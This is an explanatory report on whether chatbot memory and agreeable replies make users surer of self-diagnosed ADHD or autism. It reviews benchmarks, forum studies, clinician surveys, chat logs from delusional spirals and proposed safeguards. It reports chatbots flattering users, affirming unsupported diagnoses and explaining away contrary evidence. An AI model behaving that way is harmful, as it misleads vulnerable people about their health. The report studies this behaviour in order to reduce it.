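Tests of memory also show what users would lose without it. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions from MemSyco-Bench. Removing every memory produced the least sycophancy overall, but Llama 3.1 8B then averaged only 13.5 percent accuracy across the five tasks, compared with 44 percent when a filter kept, rewrote or dropped each memory. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can't answer a question about preferences it has never seen. The filter also reduced sycophancy on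 factual questions in all four models. When it rewrote a belief, it added a reminder such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact", which would suit a self-label well.

Simpler filters can discard helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories that were close in meaning to the question. The strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 percent, but it raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20 to 97 percent.

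A chatbot with a long memory could even help someone give up a mistaken label by recalling details that a doctor may never hear in a 40-minute appointment. If it had kept dated notes, it might point out that the invented user complains about her concentration only in weeks when she sleeps badly, or that she spent the previous winter reading long novels without trouble.

When evidence contradicts a remembered label, the model has to give the evidence more weight than the label. In the MemSyco-Bench tests where a memory conflicted with evidence, the memory system A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both every time, but the model answered only 26 percent of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 83 percent correctly with the same system, so a better model can evidently weigh the two. But the software also has to retrieve the evidence. Another memory system, LightMem, gave Qwen3-8B only the misleading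 memory in 89 percent of cases, and the model got none of those right.

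## What has been observed in actual use

Nearly all the people in those memory tests were invented. Evidence about real people comes from public posts, surveys, chat logs, medical records and clinical trials, and researchers mostly gathered it to answer other questions. The closest thing to an observed case of hardening is a sentence that one autistic person posted online.

### Autistic users who asked ChatGPT about themselves

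Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analyzed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr. They searched for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, used a model to remove those that weren't first-person accounts, and sorted the rest by theme. People used ChatGPT to get started on tasks, to calm down and to soften blunt emails. Some used it to validate their identity as autistic. One person had it write a detailed questionnaire based on the DSM-5 criteria, which they said helped them "confirm, without a shadow of a doubt, that I am in fact autistic".

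Hardening would look much like this from the outside. The word "confirm" suggests that the writer already suspected autism, and they ended up with no doubt. But the post doesn't show how certain they were before, and going through the criteria one by one is a better method than asking the chatbot to agree. Doing so may have reminded the writer of real evidence from childhood.

Still, a questionnaire can rarely justify that much certainty. For someone's answers to justify going from 50 to 99 percent sure, autistic people would have to be 99 times as likely as other people to give them, and many people who aren't autistic hate small talk and loud rooms. Either this writer had a lot of other evidence, or they became surer than the questionnaire warranted.

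Other users compared their own minds with the chatbot's. "Either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI," one wrote. According to Ma and colleagues, people recognized their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's literal style and went from feeling defective to feeling understood. Feeling understood may be a real comfort, but the resemblance is poor evidence of autism because chatbots tend to adapt to how a user writes.

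Some posters warned the others. One pointed out that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you" and called it one of the worst ways to diagnose autism. Another had gotten ChatGPT to describe itself as autistic, or at least "autism-adjacent", which suggests that its agreement does little to test a user's self-label.

The researchers kept only posts by people who identified as autistic, which limits what anyone can conclude about hardening. Someone who asked ChatGPT about autism, decided that social anxiety fitted better and forgot about it would probably never have posted, and the filter should have removed the post if they had. The collection therefore consists of posts by people who kept the label, and it would look much the same whether ChatGPT persuades most unsure users that they are autistic or that they are not.

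### Mental health forums on Reddit

A broader collection of posts gives some idea of how often people ask chatbots this kind of question. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) narrowed 4.7 million posts from 47 Reddit mental health communities to 5,126 whose writers had used AI for therapy or emotional support, or were asking about it. Models classified each post. Emotional support was the most common use, at 18 percent. Symptom assessment, the category closest to the invented user's question, made up 7.3 percent.

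About half of the posts (51 percent) mentioned a risk or limitation, and 9.6 percent were about misinformation and errors. This worry was most strongly associated with symptom assessment, so some people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms distrust the answer, which should protect them. But forum complaints are a poor way to detect hardening, because someone whose belief has hardened thinks the chatbot was right and has nothing to complain about.

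Aghakhani and Rezapour also found "reassurance loops", in which people repeatedly seek comfort and their anxiety gets worse. These loops are easy to mistake for hardening because both can involve asking the same question many times, but in a loop the relief wears off and the doubt returns. A user who has asked forty times whether she has ADHD may be much less settled on the label than one who asked once and then bought a planner to manage it.

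An older study suggests that excessive validation doesn't depend on memory. For *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) read posts and comments on the r/ChatGPT forum from the first year after ChatGPT's release, before it had saved memories. Users said that ChatGPT helped them make sense of their mental states, but some worried that it affirmed whatever they told it.

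Posts like these each capture a single moment, and Aghakhani and Rezapour acknowledge that the ones they studied can't show how any one user changed over time. A researcher could follow individual Reddit accounts and check whether "I might have ADHD" becomes "my ADHD" after the person starts using a chatbot. But the same change would appear if a doctor had diagnosed the person in the meantime and they hadn't mentioned it.

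### What psychologists hear from patients

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association emailed more than 22,000 licensed psychologists in the United States about chatbots, and 1,242 responded, a completion rate of 6.3 percent. The table shows some results from the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*.

| What psychologists reported about their patients | Share of psychologists |
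|---|---|
| Used AI to self-diagnose | 39% |
| Used AI as an additional mental health professional | 35% |
| Felt supported or validated by a chatbot* | 68% |
| Used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills* | 41% |
| Were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree* | 36% |
| Were developing distorted thinking or delusions* | 15% |

*These figures are for psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, though the association's release is less clear about this for the last two than for the first two.

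The table gives percentages of psychologists, so the first row doesn't mean that 39 percent of patients diagnose themselves with AI. A psychologist could answer yes because of a single patient. If every psychologist had 40 patients, patients were spread at random, and only 1.2 percent of them had used AI to self-diagnose and told their psychologist, about 38 percent of psychologists would have at least one such patient. The true share of patients who self-diagnose with AI could be much higher than 1.2 percent, because many patients don't mention it and a psychologist with ten such patients counts the same as a psychologist with one.

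The same applies to the 15 percent who reported distorted thinking. A fair number of psychologists will have seen even a rare problem, and their answers can't show that the chatbot caused it. The low completion rate adds to the uncertainty, because psychologists who had seen something alarming or were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply.

The 68 percent figure combines support with validation, so it doesn't measure hardening. It includes both a patient whose chatbot said it was all right to grieve and one whose chatbot agreed that she was autistic. Answers to the question about distorted thinking wouldn't reliably identify hardened self-labels either, because few psychologists would call a person's belief that they have ADHD distorted.

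Psychologists also depend on what patients tell them. Kahlon and colleagues note that in some reported cases of psychosis, patients disclosed their chatbot use but not what they had told the chatbot. A psychologist could therefore report that a patient had used AI to self-diagnose without knowing whether the chatbot suggested the label, confirmed it or argued against it. The invented user wouldn't be in the survey, because she has no therapist. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* makes the same point about the general public.

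In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients on their first visit to the psychotherapy clinic of a German university hospital. Of the 812 respondents, all adults with at least one diagnosed mental disorder, 245 (30.1 percent) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health at some point. Their average age was 35, compared with 44 for the others. Among those who gave a frequency, about a third had used one only once in the previous three months, and 14 percent used one daily.

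These patients rated how useful, understandable and trustworthy the chatbot was, and whether it made them feel understood. Nobody asked what they thought was wrong with them. The clinic would have been a good place to ask, because patients filled in the questionnaire before a clinician assessed them. Two more questions, "What diagnosis do you expect?" and "How sure are you?", would have shown whether chatbot users arrived with firmer self-labels than other patients, and whether those labels were more or less accurate. Firmer labels among chatbot users still wouldn't prove that the chatbot had made them surer, since people who are already convinced may be more eager to discuss the subject with a chatbot.

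The 93 Austrian psychologists who described patients hoping for a particular diagnosis gave more relevant evidence, but the researchers didn't ask them about chatbots.

What people say they want from a chatbot is somewhat encouraging. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or support ranked honesty above warmth overall. Cheng's participants, by contrast, gave higher ratings to the chatbot that agreed with them. Both findings can be true because people seldom think an answer is dishonest when it agrees with them. If the invented user asked for an honest opinion and was told that she probably has ADHD, she would believe the answer was honest.

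### Severe cases and what they can show

The most detailed records of chatbots reinforcing beliefs come from people who suffered serious harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the logs of 19 users, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. One user believed they had found a way to travel faster than light, and another thought the chatbot was a sentient being in torment. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

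A model labeled every message using the researchers' 28 categories. On average, it found positive affirmation in 65 percent of the chatbot messages each user received. Sycophancy as a whole appeared in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages according to one part of the paper and more than 80 percent according to another. Both figures are high, but the category includes summaries of what the user just said, which any good listener gives.

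In the category for diagnoses, the model flagged 2,477 messages in which users said they had, or believed they had, a mental disorder, and 15 of the 19 users wrote at least five of these. The examples in the instructions include both "I think I have ADHD" and "I have bipolar", so the count mixes tentative self-labels with formal diagnoses and illnesses from years ago. The researchers checked ten of the flagged messages themselves and agreed with the model on six.

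Moore and colleagues were studying delusions and didn't examine whether these statements became firmer, but their data might make that possible. Many of the logs have timestamps, so someone with access could put each user's statements about a diagnosis in order, check whether "I think I have" changes to "I have", and read what the chatbot said in between. With 19 users, this would produce only a handful of case histories, but they would be the first based on full transcripts rather than memory.

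Another category covers chatbot messages that explain away contrary evidence. One user showed the chatbot articles and objections from people they knew, and it dismissed both. The model flagged this behavior in an average of 2.7 percent of chatbot messages, but that figure is uncertain. Human coders checked 20 messages for the behavior, and there was no message in which most of them agreed it had occurred.

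The study also had no comparison group. The researchers accepted only logs from people who reported harm, and excluded those that showed no evidence of delusions. Millions of other users may have received just as much praise from GPT-4o without serious harm.

Researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, in 11 cases.

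These figures don't give a reliable rate. Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07 percent, which is surely too low because clinicians can only write down what they hear about, and they often don't ask. Thirty-eight out of 126 is 30 percent, which is probably too high because clinicians are more likely to mention ChatGPT when it seems to have caused trouble. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks there are many more cases than these 38, but he also says that a causal link is difficult to prove.

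Aarhus University's *New research* also reports that some patients used chatbots in ways that might be constructive, such as to understand their symptoms. Many of them may well have benefited, but a self-label could also start to harden during this kind of use. A clinician's note that a patient had "read about ADHD with ChatGPT" wouldn't show which had happened.

Surveys suggest that milder versions of these experiences are fairly common among vulnerable people. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 about delusion-like experiences involving chatbots, such as using one in ways that reinforced paranoid or grandiose beliefs. Among those whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a raised risk of psychosis, between 13.3 and 30.7 percent agreed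 with each item. In this group, 22 percent used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10 percent of the others. Since everyone answered only once, heavy use might have contributed to the strange beliefs, or people who already had such beliefs might have been more drawn to chatbots.

Together, these sources are strong evidence that reinforcement happens outside simulations. Real users have brought false beliefs to chatbots, and the chatbots have kept supporting those beliefs for thousands of messages. It's much less clear whether chatbots do the same with ordinary self-labels.

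One reason for doubt is the difference in amount of use. The heaviest user in the American logs exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day. The invented user asked one question one evening and came back a month later for help with her schedule. People prone to delusions also tend to discount evidence against their beliefs, and she has shown no sign of that. She can also get an assessment for ADHD, whereas someone who believes a chatbot is secretly conscious can't get that belief tested.

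In one respect, a self-label may be easier to harden than a delusion, because it sounds reasonable and the people around the user have little cause to question it. If a user told her sister that she had invented faster-than-light travel, her sister would object at once and probably call someone. If she said she thought she had ADHD, her sister might simply agree that it made sense. The severe cases could therefore make the risk to ordinary users look larger than it is, or they could hide a milder and more common problem that never reaches a psychiatrist, and they aren't enough to determine which.

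### Trials of therapy chatbots and studies of companions

Randomized trials can show cause and effect, and researchers have run several with chatbots built for mental health. The best-known recent one tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that experts fine-tuned for treatment. According to Moore and colleagues, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot had significantly fewer symptoms afterwards than people on a waiting list. The result is encouraging, but people on a waiting list get neither treatment nor attention, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot's methods.

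According to Varadarajan and colleagues, trials of this kind report reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems but tend to exclude those with acute or high-risk conditions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that evaluations of the older chatbots Woebot and Wysa looked at depression and anxiety symptoms, whether people found the chatbots acceptable and how much they used them. It calls the evidence preliminary.

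None of these reported outcomes measures whether people believe they have a particular disorder, and symptom scores are a poor substitute. In the Toronto workshop experiment, participants became much more likely to think they had ADHD while their reported symptoms hardly changed. Measuring only symptoms would have shown almost no effect. A therapy chatbot might even reduce someone's distress by persuading her that she has a lifelong condition, and researchers who measured only symptoms would count that as a success, which would be fair for some patients.

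People in these trials also usually enter with a recognized problem that the chatbot is meant to treat, while the invented user doesn't know what her problem is. A specialized chatbot that clinicians have designed and supervised may handle a self-label quite differently from the general-purpose product on her phone.

Companion chatbots should be the most informative case, since people talk to them often and over long periods. Of the 846 young people in Buck and Maheux's survey who had used generative AI, 37 percent regarded an AI system as a companion. In the Reddit posts that Aghakhani and Rezapour collected, posts about companionship expressed negative feelings about AI more often than posts about most other uses, and their writers often worried about dependence.

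Research on companion chatbots has mostly concerned their effects on users' social lives. Jung and colleagues mention work in which a chatbot relieved the loneliness of isolated people, and the AWARE paper cites studies that raise concerns about emotional reliance and the loss of human relationships. As described in these papers, none of this work measured whether users came to see themselves as having a disorder. A lonely user could feel less alone while growing surer that he is autistic, and a loneliness scale would detect only the first change.

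### The trial that is missing

None of these studies measured how sure people were of a self-label before and after they used a chatbot, tracked that certainty over time, or compared the same chatbot with memory on and off. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, argues that researchers should judge chatbots by how users change over a series of conversations, because risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. The paper focuses on delusions and suicidal crises, but its argument applies at least as well to a belief that might strengthen over weeks.

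A suitable trial would recruit adults who suspect that they have ADHD, have never had an assessment and put their certainty somewhere between 20 and 70 percent. People who are already at 95 percent have little room to move. The researchers would assign them at random to three groups for twelve weeks:

- The first group reads a neutral leaflet about attention problems and doesn't discuss the question with a chatbot.
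- The second discusses it with a chatbot that remembers ordinary details, such as the user's job and tastes, but saves nothing about diagnoses.
- The third uses the same chatbot with its usual memory, which can save the self-label.

Switching memory off for the second group would change too much at once, though it would be easier. People might find a chatbot without memory annoying and use it less, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the stored label or from the extra conversations. If both chatbots remember other details, such as the user's dog, the main difference left is the label. The gap between the second and third groups would then estimate the effect of remembering the label, and the gap between the first and second would estimate the effect of the conversations.

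Everyone would first ask the chatbot about ADHD or read about it, and would then use the chatbot for whatever they liked. The researchers would need permission to save the transcripts and the memory notes. Without these records, if the third group became no surer, nobody would know whether storing the label was harmless or the software had never stored it.

Participants would rate how certain they are that they have ADHD, from 0 to 100, at the start, after four weeks and after twelve. Asking every day would be a mistake, because the repetition could make anyone more certain. For the same reason, the researchers should mix the question in with others about sleep, stress and work.

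One person becoming more certain that she has ADHD wouldn't prove that her belief had hardened, since she might have found old school reports that support it. Averages across a group are more revealing. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 40 percent chance that they have ADHD, and 40 of them have it. Good evidence might move 40 people up to 70 percent and the other 60 down to 20 percent, leaving the average at 40 percent. A chatbot that agreed with everyone might instead move all 100 to 60 percent. When a group's average starts out about right, good evidence should spread people's beliefs apart without raising the average, whereas flattery makes everyone more certain.

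Real participants may well start out too confident or too doubtful, so the trial should end with a full assessment for everyone. The clinicians shouldn't know which group a person was in, and they should ask parents or look at school reports where possible. Random assignment should give the three groups about the same share of people with ADHD. Suppose 40 percent of each group turn out to have it. If average certainty just before the assessment was 42 percent in the leaflet group and 58 percent in the group whose chatbot remembered the label, most of the chatbot group's extra certainty was unjustified.

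The assessment would also test how ready people are to revise the label. A week after telling some participants that they don't have ADHD, the researchers would ask again how certain they are that they have it. They should compare odds rather than percentage points, because a drop from 90 to 69 percent and a drop from 50 to 20 percent both cut the odds to about a quarter of what they were, although the second drop looks larger. If people whose chatbot remembered the label cut their odds by a smaller factor after hearing the same kind of news, they have become harder to persuade.

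The trial would have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group, giving an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is

*n* ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If certainty ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take 16 × (25/5)² = 400 people per group. Adjusting for each person's starting rating would reduce this to about 256, if starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.6. Allowing for a quarter of participants to drop out raises it to about 340 per group, or roughly 1,000 across three groups. Detecting a 10-point difference would take a quarter as many people. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has yet published the ratings needed to choose better ones.

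The assessments would be the expensive part of the trial, but they would also make it easier to justify. Every participant would get an answer that many people wait years for, and the chatbots would be no worse than the ones people already use at home. The researchers would still need to watch for participants who became distressed or stopped taking a prescribed drug.

A company such as OpenAI could run the comparison on its own product, since it controls what the memory saves. Outside researchers would probably have to build their own chatbot from a commercial model and an existing memory system. They could see every note it stored, but critics could fairly object that ChatGPT's memory works differently.

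## Safeguards in product design and clinical practice

Developers and clinicians could keep a tentative self-label from hardening when the chatbot first replies, when software writes a note about the conversation, when a later chat uses that note, or when the user sees a professional. No one has yet tested whether any of these safeguards affects how sure real chatbot users become of a label. The case for each safeguard rests on related experiments or only on its being easy to adopt.

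### Changing what the software remembers

The most prominent call to limit chatbot memory is meant to reduce emotional dependency. In its November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association asks developers for features such as "limiting the AI's memory to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship", reminders to take breaks, and a less humanlike design. Elsewhere the association warns that agreeable chatbots can entrench what a user already believes, but it doesn't connect that risk with memory.

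Weakening the illusion of friendship and keeping a tentative self-label from hardening call for different designs. For the first, a developer might make the chatbot discard personal details, such as the name of the user's dog or last week's joke, but keep "User has ADHD" as useful information. For the second, the developer could keep the personal details and change how the chatbot handles the diagnosis.

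The simplest change is to save the user's doubt, the date and the source along with the label. After the invented user's first chat, the note might be "March 2026: user asked whether recent distraction could be ADHD. Began after a job change. No assessment so far." In Kwon's experiments, models that had to shorten notes kept an expression of doubt more often when it was in a labeled field, but they still dropped it much of the time. A developer could put the certainty and the date in separate database fields that the summarizing model can't rewrite. The model that answers the user would still have to take those fields into account. The filter that Sharma and colleagues tested, which marks a stored belief as a belief, suggests that models can do this. The change adds about twenty words to each note and doesn't disadvantage users whose label is correct.

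Software could also refuse to save any diagnosis that the user hasn't mentioned herself. This would stop it from recording the chatbot's own "That does sound like ADHD" as a fact about her. Zhan and colleagues found this kind of mistake in nearly every combination of model and instructions they tested. The software could still save her own guess that she has ADHD. Little useful information would be lost, because the software can save the difficulty instead. "Finds loud bars painful" is a better basis for advice about a party than "autistic", and it stays true even if the label is wrong.

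Asking permission before saving a health label would give the user a chance to notice and correct it. Users would get few of these requests, which matters because constant questions would annoy them. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 saved memories among 65 users, and about 4 percent contained health information, so ChatGPT would have asked an average of just over one question per user. Zaman and Hoque found a higher share, 18 percent, in a separate set of 7,051 memories from 766 users, but that still averages fewer than two questions per user.

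The wording of the question probably matters more than the number. "Shall I remember that you have ADHD?" makes the user confirm a diagnosis to get a convenience, and many people would tap yes without thinking. "Shall I remember that you're wondering about ADHD?" avoids this. Someone would also have to check that the software follows the rule. ChatGPT stored health information for 35 percent of the participants in Dash's study despite OpenAI's policy of saving it only on request, though a few of them may have asked it to.

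A tentative label could also expire, so that the software stops using it after, say, three months unless the user brings it up again. This would help if the invented user decides in May that the job was the problem and never tells the chatbot. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, models often kept following old preferences after users had explicitly changed them, so someone who changes her mind without saying so is even less likely to get advice that fits.

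Letting a stored self-label expire would work only if mentions by the user, but not by the chatbot, reset the expiry date. Otherwise, every reply about ADHD would extend the label. The software would also have to preserve the original date each time it rewrote its summary. Expiry would burden people with lifelong conditions, who would have to explain themselves again every few months. Developers could exempt formal diagnoses, but that would favor people who can afford an assessment.

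Chats without memory do not store the label, but users have to start one before they ask, when they have no reason to think the question will matter later. A chatbot could suggest one whenever someone asks about a diagnosis, but the user would then lose a dated record that might eventually count against the label. A chat without memory also does not prevent a flattering first reply.

### Changing the first reply

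Suppose the invented user types that since she changed jobs she has been rereading emails, losing track in meetings and leaving tasks half done, and asks whether it could be ADHD. A weak reply might be:

> That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you're asking. Rereading emails, zoning out in meetings and struggling to finish things are all classic signs of ADHD, which doctors often miss in women. None of this is a character flaw. Your brain just works differently. Would you like some ADHD-friendly strategies for your workday?

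A better one might be:

> It could be, but I can't tell from this. A new job, poor sleep, anxiety and low mood can all cause the same trouble. ADHD starts in childhood, so it would help to know what you were like at school and in earlier jobs. How long has this been going on, how are you sleeping, and is it causing real problems or mostly annoying you? In the meantime, taking notes in meetings and closing your email for an hour at a time may help whatever the cause. If it keeps getting in your way, it's worth talking to a doctor.

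Much of the weak reply is true. Adults with ADHD report all of these problems, and doctors miss the condition in women. But the reply leaves out that people with a demanding new job report the same problems. It moves from "could it be ADHD?" to "your brain just works differently" in four sentences, with no new information about her. The closing offer then makes ADHD the subject of whatever she asks next, and gives the memory software more to record.

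The better reply asks an open question about school, and her answer could be far more informative than the chatbot's agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of adults with ADHD would describe trouble in childhood, as would 40 percent of distracted adults without it. If the probability that she has ADHD was 30 percent before she answered, a history of trouble at school should raise it to about 49 percent, and a childhood without any should lower it to about 7 percent. Questions about duration can also be decisive. If the trouble began with a job she started four months ago, she doesn't yet meet the six-month requirement.

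The chatbot then has to take her answers into account. If her teachers complained every year and she lost two earlier jobs over missed deadlines, it should tell her that ADHD is now considerably more likely and that an assessment makes sense. Expressing the same doubt whatever she answered would give her as little information as always agreeing.

A developer could go further and have the model work through diagnostic criteria one at a time, which greatly reduced GPT-4o's wrong suggestions on written cases. But the user would have to answer many questions, and she might take the result as a verdict, as the autistic person who had ChatGPT write a questionnaire apparently did. The model could instead use the criteria to choose its next question without giving her a score.

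The chatbot could also briefly explain the nocebo effect: "Once you start looking for signs of ADHD, you'll notice lapses that everyone has, so pay attention to the good days too." In the Toronto trial, nocebo education through a ten-minute talk and a writing exercise reduced the rise in belief, but a sentence or two from a chatbot may do much less. The explanation could also sound like "it's all in your head", which many people with real conditions have heard before. She would probably take it better if the chatbot asked about her difficulties first.

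Many products rely on a simpler safeguard, a notice that the chatbot can't diagnose anyone. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 768 college students read a description of a university chatbot. For a random half of the students, the description included a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or emergency help. The warning raised students' awareness of these limits by 0.96 standard deviations. Students who were more aware of the limits rated themselves as less likely to over-rely on the chatbot and more willing to seek professional help.

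The first result is unsurprising, because the awareness questions covered much the same points as the warning the students had just read. The link to over-reliance is a correlation, and nobody in the study used a chatbot. A warning can also have little effect if the next sentence contradicts it. A chatbot that says "I'm not a doctor, but this really does sound like ADHD" may even seem more trustworthy, because it appears honest about its limits.

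### What developers promise and what they have tested

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy on memory. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision of it on October 29, 2026. The revision includes a new section called "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, explains its main principles:

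- A model shouldn't use a memory just because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the memory is out of date or that the model has misunderstood it.
- It shouldn't save a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user describes it that way.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, it should ask or state its assumption.

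These principles cover most of the memory safeguards above. The invented user asked about ADHD only once, the subject is sensitive, and her question may be out of date by the next month. If she then asked for help with her schedule, a model that followed the Spec would probably leave the question out or check with her first. This is an inference, because the principles are about context in general. KIberblick's example of sensitive information is a pregnancy, which the model shouldn't reveal when it drafts a message to the user's colleagues. That example is about privacy, and a model could keep a self-label private while still strengthening it.

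Under the Spec, the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. An earlier update in August clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. "Since I have ADHD, how should I plan my week?" contains an unsupported premise if nobody has assessed the user. But a chatbot that objected every time would be very irritating, and for many users it would be wrong. Self-labels are therefore a difficult case, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

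All of this is stated policy, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented the first full version of an OpenAI test suite that measures how well models follow the Spec. That was seven months before the new principles on memory, so this version couldn't have tested whether models follow those principles.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT that reduced replies falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If 20 percent of replies fell short before the update, 4 to 7 percent still would. The work concerned emotional distress and reliance on the chatbot, and a calm question about ADHD involves neither.

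OpenAI tightened its release process after it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. The company wrote that problems with a model's personality should now be "launch blocking" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also acknowledged that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The new process could catch a model that hardens self-labels only if OpenAI tests for that before launch.

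Anthropic sets out its policy for Claude, the model it makes, in what it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz observes that this document emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's contains rules. Emphasizing character may produce good judgment in cases that rules don't cover, but it also makes a precise test for self-labels harder to derive. Willison quotes Anthropic's published measurements of sycophancy in Claude's conversations. Two subjects stood out, with sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. These figures are more informative than a stated policy because they come from actual use. They also suggest that a low average can hide a high rate in one area, so a company would have to measure conversations about self-diagnosis separately.

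The gap between policy and behavior has been widest among companion products. Character.AI forbids characters that give medical advice, yet Hengesbach and Winters found popular ones posing as therapists. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, cites reporting that chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms invented degrees and license numbers. Some also promised confidentiality, although both companies' privacy policies allow the companies to use what people type, including for marketing. The editorial contrasts these products with Wysa and the now-defunct Woebot, which mental health professionals helped design and whose makers described them as additions to professional care. But far more people use the general-purpose and companion products.

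In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe efforts to address sycophancy as uneven, largely developer-led and only partly transparent. They want companies to measure sycophancy with validated tests before a release and track harm afterwards, much as drug companies have to monitor side effects. For self-labels, developers could compare a model's answers about lifelong and recent trouble with and without a stored label. Monitoring after release would be harder because users whose labels have hardened would have no complaint to report.

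### The psychologists' guide for users

In June 2026, the American Psychological Association published a guide for people who use AI for mental health advice. It recommends that they:

- check any medical or mental health information with a health care practitioner
- ask for strategies based on established therapies
- tell the chatbot to challenge their thinking or offer other perspectives
- limit their use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, work, hobbies or seeing people

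eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* adds that the guide considers AI useful for organizing thoughts and preparing for appointments. That would suit the invented user well. She could ask the chatbot to help her write a one-page history of her attention problems, with dates, and take it to a doctor.

The advice to ask for a challenge is the most relevant to hardening, but its value is limited. If someone tells a chatbot to argue against ADHD, it will do so whether or not she has it, so its disagreement is no more informative than automatic agreement. The content of its objections can still help. If it points out that ADHD doesn't begin at 34, she can check that and compare it with her own childhood. Asking "What would I expect to see if this weren't ADHD?" is probably better than saying "Tell me why I'm wrong."

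The guide also relies on users to protect themselves. People who still doubt their self-label are the most likely to ask a chatbot to challenge it, but people who are already sure probably need the challenge more. Checking with a practitioner is good advice for both groups, but for someone facing a two-year waiting list, the appointment may come too late to keep the label from hardening. The guide's limits on use mainly protect against dependency.

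Scientific American reports that the association has also started a "digital badge" program, which rates digital mental health tools, including AI products, on their scientific support and privacy protections. A badge could help people choose a wellness app, but it would help less with self-labels unless reviewers also examined how a product responds when a user guesses at a diagnosis and what it stores afterwards.

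### What clinicians can do

A clinician can't correct for a chatbot's influence without knowing about it, and patients often don't mention it. Kahlon and colleagues describe a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2 percent had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3 percent had told nobody. But chatbot users were more likely than others to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months, so a doctor probably could have asked many of them about their chatbot use.

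Kahlon and colleagues describe an approach in which the clinician first treats chatbot use as normal, then explores what the patient found helpful before raising any concerns. The clinician then invites the patient to bring their questions and the chatbot's replies to later visits. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for clinicians, likewise recommends first finding out what need the patient is trying to meet. A man who asked ChatGPT about autism because he couldn't get an appointment needs a referral, but a referral alone won't meet his need if he asked because he has felt defective all his life.

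When a patient has a self-label such as ADHD, the clinician would also want to know whether she thought of it before opening the chatbot, how sure she was then, and how sure she is now. If she went from 30 to 90 percent, the clinician would want to know what she learned in between.

A clinician can learn things from a patient's chatbot conversation that the patient's memory of it can't provide. If she described daydreaming at school only after the chatbot asked about it, her account is weaker evidence than it sounds. The clinician should take her account more seriously if she described a lifelong pattern in her first message, before the chatbot had said anything about ADHD.

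Reading a patient's entire chat history is impractical for a clinician. A conversation of 100 messages averaging 100 words each would take about 40 minutes to read, as long as an appointment. It may also contain things about her marriage that the patient doesn't want to share. She could instead search for the first chat that mentions the label and bring that one, along with anything about the diagnosis in the chatbot's memory summary. She and the clinician could correct the summary together.

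The American Psychological Association also advises clinicians to watch for patients who use chatbots for reassurance or validation, particularly those with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A careful explanation of the evidence may be what a patient with a hardened label is missing, but yet another explanation could feed the habit in a patient who keeps seeking reassurance.

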